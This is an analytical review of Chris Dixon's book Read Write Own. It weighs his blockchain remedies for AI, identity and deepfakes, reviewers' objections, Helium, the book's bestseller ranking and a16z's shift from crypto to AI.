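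But nothing forces Bob to use the contract. He can copy the character from Alice's website and sell the comic somewhere else, and she would have to sue him, just as she would without a blockchain. An AI company that collects the drawing from the open web doesn't have to use the contract either. Resale royalties on digital collectibles had the same weakness. The blockchain also records only that Alice registered the character, not whether she drew it.

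Much of what Story offers also exists without a blockchain. Creative Commons publishes standard licenses that anyone can attach to a work, and music-rights societies such as ASCAP have collected fees for songwriters for more than a century. Story might do this more cheaply for small sums and across borders, which is a reasonable goal for a startup but falls far short of enforcing ownership.

Dixon told McKinsey that creators could also pool their work on a blockchain and bargain with AI companies as a group. The blockchain would come with a promise never to charge them a fee, so they wouldn't be trading one greedy intermediary for another. Of his proposals for AI, this one follows most directly from the book's argument about promises. But the promise binds only the people who run the pool. AI companies would pay the group only if it could withhold something they need, and whether it could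 depends mostly on copyright law.

### Does an AI company need permission?

On that legal question, a16z has sided with AI developers. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) sets out the firm's position that anyone who can lawfully read a page should also be allowed to train a model on it. Under this position, neither copyright nor a website's terms of service should prevent such training, but developers still could not bypass a paywall or produce copies of protected work.

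Perault would let publishers state their wishes through voluntary standards modeled on robots.txt, a plain-text file that lists which pages of a site automated visitors should leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains that standard, is working on a version for AI. This is another way to publish terms without a blockchain, but developers can ignore it, as they can Story's register.

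The policy conflicts with Dixon's promise, in his *Wired* essay, that creators will have a say in how AI systems use their work. Under Perault's rules, an illustrator who posts a drawing publicly could ask AI companies not to train on it but couldn't make them stop or pay. Perault also defends people's right to have an AI summarize a public page for them, even though the summary replaces a visit to the page. The two positions are compatible where a license is still necessary, as when a company wants fans to make new stories with a famous character. Story is meant for something close to this, but this kind of licensing does little for a recipe site.

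Perault has a serious reason for his view. A duty to pay for training data would leave fewer companies able to build AI, because large companies can afford all the licenses they need and startups can't. Dixon wants creators to be paid and AI to stay open to small companies, and these aims conflict here. The firm's position also serves its interests as an investor in AI startups, which would get their training data free. Dixon told George that he expects Congress to reach a compromise that gives creators some incentive while letting AI systems exist. If so, the new covenant would come mainly from legislation, which his book treats as the second-best remedy.

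### Telling people and recordings from fakes

For identity, Dixon recommends World, another a16z investment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World and praised Dixon's book on its cover. World first checked that each user was a distinct human by scanning their iris with a device called an orb, and later accepted passports and other evidence. The user receives a cryptographic credential that websites can check in place of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep out bots.

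The credential shows that a person once passed the check, but not that the same person is typing now, because someone could sell the credential or let an AI agent use it. The check happens outside the blockchain, so everyone still relies on the orb or on the government that issued the passport. A government could issue a similar digital credential itself, and websites could verify the signature without a blockchain. A blockchain adds a common register that no single company or government controls. That could matter a good deal to people who don't trust their government, and much less to those who already use an official digital identity.

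Dixon's remedy for deepfakes is to store a fingerprint of each photo or recording on a blockchain. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. Even a slight change to the file produces a completely different string. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces strings of 256 bits. If a newspaper puts a video's fingerprint on a blockchain, anyone can later run the formula on a copy of the video and see whether the fingerprints match.

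A match shows that nobody has altered the file since Monday, but not that the video was genuine in the first place. A forger can record the fingerprint of a deepfake just as easily. A mismatch is weak evidence too, since a website that compresses the video also changes its fingerprint. Dixon partly answers this objection by suggesting that blockchains also store statements from trusted sources. But then the viewer relies on the newspaper's word, and the newspaper could sign the video directly. C2PA, a standard from a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, does this by attaching a signed history to the file, and it doesn't need a blockchain. The blockchain adds a date that is hard to forge, which would help in a dispute over which version came first.

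### Pooled computing power

Gensyn, also an a16z investment, comes closest to addressing the problem Dixon began with, the cost of building AI. In February 2025 he described it as a network for sharing computing power that was still being built. A startup that needs more computers than it owns would submit a job, and the network would divide it among people with spare machines, much as Airbnb fills spare rooms. The blockchain would keep the accounts and pay the owners.

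The hard problems are in the computing, which the blockchain would not do. The chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly, and this is far faster inside one building than over home internet connections. The startup also needs to know that a stranger's machine did the work instead of returning made-up numbers, and repeating each job to check it would wipe out the savings. Folding@home has pooled volunteers' computers for medical research since 2000 without a blockchain, but its jobs split easily into independent pieces. Payment might attract many more machines than goodwill does. But a large company could rent the same spare machines, and cheaper computing would not give a startup the data it lacks.

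When Dixon announced his fund's wider scope in *a16z Frontier* in October 2026, he wrote about blockchains mainly as a way to move money, including between AI agents. He did not mention Story, World or Gensyn.

### Open models and who controls AI

Dixon has been more flexible about the remedy in conversation than in print. Two months after writing in *Wired* that AI needs blockchains, he told George that the answer to the broken covenant "doesn't have to be a crypto-based solution". When Cowen asked about AI and politics, Dixon picked strong open-source AI as the one thing to make the future better, meaning models that anyone can download, inspect and modify.

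Dixon reasons that within a few years people may get all their news from an AI, and whoever built it could slant what they learn. Open models would give people a choice and let outsiders audit the systems. Cowen pressed him on Peru, which might hand its schools and treasury to foreign AI systems. Dixon answered that Peru would keep more control if it could adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Cowen replied that a poor country would still need an outside company to set the system up, and Dixon admitted that these were hard questions.

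The argument for open models shares the book's concern with control but doesn't need a blockchain. It also doesn't repair the covenant, since an open model that answers a question keeps the visitor from the website just as a closed one does. Funding is the weak point of open models, as it was for RSS. Dixon worries that they depend on large companies that could stop releasing them, and that even open releases often leave out the data needed to reproduce the model. For now, companies continue to release them. The best open models in December 2026 come from China and trail the leading American ones by some months.

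He gives much less attention to the possibility that AI itself is dangerous. Dixon opens the *Wired* essay by saying that "the doomers have it wrong" and that AI will not end the world, but he offers no argument for this there. He suspects that AI companies that stopped publishing their research for safety reasons were also protecting their business. He told McKinsey that making companies certify their most advanced models would favor the large ones, as he says privacy law does. Even if both points are right, they don't show that the dangers are small. The dangers matter for his own proposal because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a future model could help someone build a weapon, releasing it openly would spread that ability along with the control that Dixon wants to share.

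## What did reviewers make of the book, and how has its case held up?

Most reviewers agreed with Dixon that a few companies have too much power over the internet, but they disagreed about whether blockchains would help. Reviewers who cover crypto for a living were the most impressed.

Fortune's crypto editor, Roberts (2024, *In ‘Read Write Own,’ venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case*), called the book the most "elegant and sophisticated" argument for blockchains so far and expected it to reach university reading lists. He liked the history of computing and the explanation of take rates, but complained that Dixon never asks why such an obvious solution is taking so long to catch on, or why so many prominent projects failed or turned into scams.

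The reviewer for the crypto news site Unchained judged the book probably the best single case for why crypto matters, but found it thin on regulation and disputed Dixon's claim that Ethereum's system of deposits is as secure as Bitcoin's mining. Blockworks' *The internet is broken. What if we can fix it?* is more favorable and praises Dixon's skill at explaining jargon. Its author advises companies on marketing digital assets.

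The book trade's reviewers found the book harder to follow. Kirkus Reviews called it a "sharp-edged manifesto" but expected many readers to be mystified, and thought they should be suspicious of cryptocurrency. Publishers Weekly found it "illuminating if technical" and had trouble following how blockchains approve transactions. Even Unchained's reviewer thought newcomers might get lost, though Dixon says he wrote the book for a smart high-school student.

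Every's *Crypto's Prophet Speaks* (2024) is by a technology optimist who admires Dixon and wanted to be persuaded. He calls the arguments well reasoned but thinks Dixon blames corporations for a concentration of attention that comes from human nature. He argues that people flock to whatever they consider best, so a few winners take most of the attention on any network. Yahoo had 40 million monthly users in 1998, when 90 million people were online. On the video site Twitch, the top 1 percent of streamers made half the revenue in 2021.

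This is a good reason to doubt that blockchains would spread income much more evenly among musicians or writers. But it doesn't rebut Dixon's complaint about fees, since a network can have a handful of stars and still charge them very little. The Yahoo example somewhat supports his case, because Yahoo dominated the web without owning it, and Google displaced it within a few years.

The two hostile reviewers, White and Karpf, reject Dixon's remedy altogether. White writes in Citation Needed that his good points would fit in a blog post, and that the book will convince only people who already believe in blockchains. She also points out that he compares $3.5 billion of musicians' merchandise with $36 billion of "virtual goods" in video games, when the second figure covers all video-game revenue except hardware. Karpf faults the book's history, and thinks Dixon could have written the book in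 2022 and has learned nothing from the crash that followed, but he believes Dixon is sincere.

### The missing success story

White's main criticism is that Dixon never names a blockchain project that provides a non-speculative service at any scale. The part titled "Here and Now" would be the natural place to name one, but according to Citation Needed, Dixon spends its four and a half pages on speculation and regulation.

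Dixon answers, in a passage White quotes, that new computing platforms can take years or even decades to go from prototype to wide use. White replies that phones and headsets had to wait for smaller and cheaper parts, whereas blockchains have no such obstacle and have been around for fifteen years.

She is too quick to dismiss the technical obstacles. A transaction on Ethereum could cost several dollars when the network was busy, which was too much for most games and social networks. Developers took years to reach their target of a penny per transaction on newer networks, as Dixon told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. High fees therefore explain part of the delay, but they can't explain why people have since used the cheaper networks mostly for finance.

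### Helium

Helium is the book's closest thing to a success story. People install its wireless transmitters at home and earn tokens for extending the network. Dixon writes that technologists had dreamed for decades of a grassroots internet provider, and that Helium "got further than anyone else."

White objects that Helium's original network carried small amounts of data from devices such as sensors and didn't provide ordinary internet access. By her account in Citation Needed, it was earning about $1,150 a month in usage fees while investors valued the company at $1.2 billion, about 87,000 times a year's fees. By the time Dixon was writing, people who bought a transmitter could no longer expect to earn back its cost. The scooter company Lime, which Helium had advertised as a client, denied being one.

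In the February 2025 interview with George and Dixon, Dixon said Helium was now a phone company that charged $20 a month where Verizon charged $70. He credited the hundreds of thousands of people who had installed transmitters, which saved Helium from spending tens of billions of dollars on a network. But he didn't say how many of those transmitters served phones rather than sensors. Helium's customers use T-Mobile's network where Helium has no signal, and other companies that resell T-Mobile's service offer cheap plans without a blockchain. The low price is therefore weak evidence that the token system works.

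In April 2025 Helium announced an agreement that lets AT&T's customers connect to its hotspots. White's description of a network with almost no customers is therefore out of date, though Helium is still tiny beside Verizon. Tokens led a great many people to install equipment but did much less to create demand for it, and early buyers lost money as a result.

### The computer and the casino

Dixon divides the people around blockchains into a "computer" culture that builds services and a "casino" culture that speculates on tokens. He blames the casino for the industry's scandals and says journalists give it too much attention.

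White and Karpf both compare this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a general claim by declaring that counterexamples don't count. Projects that succeed are counted as part of the computer, and those that collapse are counted as part of the casino. Karpf argues that Axie Infinity, a video game backed by a16z, fits both descriptions. It was a working game built on a blockchain, but players spent thousands of dollars on it because they expected to earn a living from it, and many lost their money when its economy collapsed. *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk* (Tomlin, 2026) reports that Arianna Simpson, then a partner at a16z, predicted in 2021 that games like Axie would bring in the next hundreds of millions or even billions of crypto users.

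Dixon's position is more complicated than his critics suggest. Unchained reports that he thinks the speculation can't be fully separated from the technology, because people can trade any token they can own. He proposes limiting the damage with lockup periods, which would stop holders from selling for some time after a network launches. He also told Cowen that the best response to scams is regulation that requires companies to build things properly.

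The distinction would be more useful if Dixon applied it to a project's income instead of its culture. Money can come from customers who want the service or from people who hope the token will rise. When Helium collected $1,150 a month in fees, nearly everything its transmitter owners earned depended on the second group. Its finances were those of a casino, although its engineers were building a real network. Anyone could have checked where the money came from before the token's price fell, whereas Dixon applies his label afterward.

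### Undisclosed investments

White, Karpf and Roberts all object that Dixon doesn't tell readers when he is praising his own firm's investments. Roberts was most startled by the passage on Helium, because a16z was the project's main investor. He also lists failures that Dixon leaves out, including Dfinity, which raised nearly $170 million for a "world computer" and has little to show for it, and BitClout, which let people trade tokens tied to real people's names and likenesses without their permission. Dixon also doesn't mention the accusation that venture firms sell their tokens to the public before ordinary buyers can get out.

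In his defense, it is obvious to anyone who picks up the book that Dixon invests in this field. Karpf notes that the jacket advertises his first place on Forbes's 2022 list of the best venture capitalists. But readers can't tell from this which companies he has a stake in. Dixon often volunteers that information in interviews, as he did when he told George that a16z had invested in World, so he could easily have added a sentence about it to the book.

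Dixon's argument can be right even though he is an investor. The omission matters most for his examples, because readers can't tell whether he chose Helium as the best case or as one he had invested in, and they don't see the investments that failed.

### Who bears the risk when tokens are wages

Dixon celebrates the prospect of blockchain networks turning company jobs into tasks that anyone can do for tokens. In a passage Roberts quotes, Dixon argues that this would let people anywhere contribute and give them a reason to help the network succeed. Karpf replies that it would also make them bear losses that now fall on investors.

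Suppose a developer accepts $5,000 in tokens for a month's work, and the price falls by 80 percent before she sells them. She is left with $1,000. On a salary, she would have received the full $5,000, and the company's owners would have taken the loss. Startup employees often accept shares too, but usually on top of a salary. Karpf extends the point to fans who own a stake in a film series, since they would lose money on a bad sequel.

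The developer could protect herself by selling the tokens on the day she receives them, but then she would lose the stake that is supposed to motivate her. If Dixon's lockup periods applied to her, she couldn't sell them that day. The network could instead pay her in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. That would solve Karpf's problem, but she would then be working as a contractor without owning part of the network.

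### The jacket and the bestseller list

The praise on the book's jacket is publicity, and some of it comes from people connected to Dixon's firm, such as Sam Altman. The book reached number nine on the New York Times nonfiction bestseller list for the week ending February 3, 2024, but the newspaper marked it with a dagger, which means the count included bulk purchases.

Vice's *How Tech Firms Made a Crypto-Boosting Book an NYT Best Seller* identified two of the buyers. Syndicate, a small company funded by a16z, bought copies for its staff. Electric Capital, an investment firm that had joined a16z in funding rounds, bought 1,401 copies to give away, one more than the distributor's previous record. Vice cites research showing that a nonfiction book could make the list with about 2,000 sales. An a16z spokesperson took the ranking as a sign that the book was resonating with many communities.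 The Times doesn't publish which orders it counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the book would have made the list without these purchases.

### What people used instead

Fourteen months after publication, Dixon gave a more modest account of where blockchains were succeeding. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that adoption was "mostly in financial applications." He still thought blockchains could do interesting things for social networks. But with three billion people using Facebook's apps, he suggested that some of the competition among social networks might already be over, and that even a much better service might not overcome the network effects.

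This is a large concession, because social networks are the book's main example of what needs fixing. He soon had more reason to make it. Farcaster, a social network built on an open protocol and backed by a16z and others, raised $150 million in 2024 at a valuation of about $1 billion. Huxiu's *a16z“杀死”Crypto* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Farcaster's founder announced the return of $180 million to investors and sold the protocol to Neynar, an infrastructure company. The network had only 250,000 monthly users. By October, Fernandez's *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán* (2026) was discussing its place in Balaji Srinivasan's plan to develop communities in Kazakhstan with housing, training and jobs.

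Dixon blames RSS's defeat on missing features and a lack of funding. Farcaster had enough money to give $180 million back, and people still didn't join. This suggests that money alone won't overcome the advantage of a network that people's friends already use. But one failure doesn't prove that every such network will fail, and Farcaster's money came from venture investors, so it didn't test whether a treasury of tokens would attract people.

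Stablecoins have done much better. An issuer takes in a dollar, holds it in reserve and creates a token that the holder can redeem for a dollar. Dixon told Cowen that stablecoin transactions had reached $3.5 trillion in a month, citing a dashboard run by Visa. That total includes trading and automated transfers, so it is much larger than what people spend on goods and services. He also described uses such as paying invoices in several countries and moving a company's money across borders. Stripe, a large payments company whose founders had soured on crypto years earlier, had bought a stablecoin business.

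Cowen worried that people would move their money to foreign stablecoin issuers that paid more by keeping smaller reserves, and that these issuers could suffer runs. Dixon hoped that US law would set a standard other countries would copy. Congress set a US standard in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to hold full reserves. The value of stablecoins in circulation passed $300 billion that October. Huxiu says that stablecoins handled more cross-border payments than Visa in 2026, but gives no source. Stablecoins' share of ordinary payments is much less certain than their growth.

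The number of people using crypto has grown less impressively. Tomlin cites an estimate of 40 to 70 million monthly users from a16z's own 2025 report and compares it with Dixon's talk of a billion daily users. Dixon was describing how valuable a billion users would be and set no deadline, so this isn't a failed forecast. His colleague Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, was less careful. In 2014 he bet that a tenth of Americans would be using Bitcoin every month by 2019, and he lost. Every's reviewer made a better prediction in February 2024, when he wrote that sending money abroad was a sensible use for blockchains but that Dixon's larger ambitions would fall short.

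### From a16z Crypto to a16z Frontier

In *a16z Frontier*, his announcement of October 22, 2026, Dixon explained why the fund was expanding into AI and robotics. He wrote that blockchains had spread so widely that it had become less clear what counts as crypto. Wall Street firms now launch products on them, and he thinks it makes more sense to define a company by what it does than by the technology it uses. He presents the change as a return to his earlier habit of backing things that look futuristic, such as drones and virtual-reality headsets.

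Dixon still expects blockchains to play "a significant role". They would move money and, as the book argued, help new networks attract their first users. But he doesn't mention users owning networks, and he welcomes developers' ability to build both centralized and decentralized financial services on blockchains.

Grigera Naón (2026) points out in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund* that in May a spokesperson had called the firm's new $2.2 billion fund "100% dedicated" to crypto entrepreneurs. The firm was already widening its scope by June, when it led a $33 million investment in Ornn, which develops financial products for the market in AI computing power. Two other prominent crypto investors, Paradigm and Haun Ventures, also widened their scope in 2026.

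Investment trends explain the change of name more simply than blurred lines do. Huxiu reports that investors put $510 billion into startups worldwide in the first half of 2026. Crypto companies received $10.8 billion, about 2 percent of the total, and AI companies took most of the rest. Any venture firm would notice this, whatever it thought of blockchains. The change of name is therefore weak evidence of whether the book is right, although it shows that Dixon no longer wants a fund devoted to its thesis alone.

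### Payments or ownership?

Huxiu is harsher, arguing that Dixon's vision lost even though blockchains won. It says he had promised that people would knowingly own their digital lives, but was now content for the technology to go unnoticed. This part of the criticism is weak, because Dixon's argument is about who controls a network, and users can benefit from a blockchain without noticing it. Email is still open, for example, though most people don't think about its protocol when they send a message.

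Huxiu's argument about control is stronger. A company issues each of the major stablecoins, holds the reserve and can freeze tokens at a particular address. The smart contract enforces the company's decision instead of preventing it. A token holder has a claim to a dollar, but no vote and no share in the issuer's profits. If Alice keeps $1,000 in a stablecoin and the issuer earns 4 percent on government debt, the issuer makes $40 a year, and the GENIUS Act forbids it to pay her interest. The issuer's take rate is then 100 percent, as Facebook's is by the same measure.

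Stablecoins support other parts of the book's argument better. Developers can build a wallet or an app for an existing stablecoin without negotiating with a bank, users can leave an app they dislike and take their money with them, and transfers are cheap. Stablecoins are therefore good evidence that open blockchains can make payments cheaper and easier to build on, but they provide almost no evidence that users will come to own the networks they use.

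Dixon's own hopes for stablecoins also involve established companies. He told Cowen he expected Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to enter the business, and hoped banks would issue stablecoins as they now issue credit cards. His example of how stablecoins could reduce invoice fraud was a payment that a computer checks against a Stripe database.
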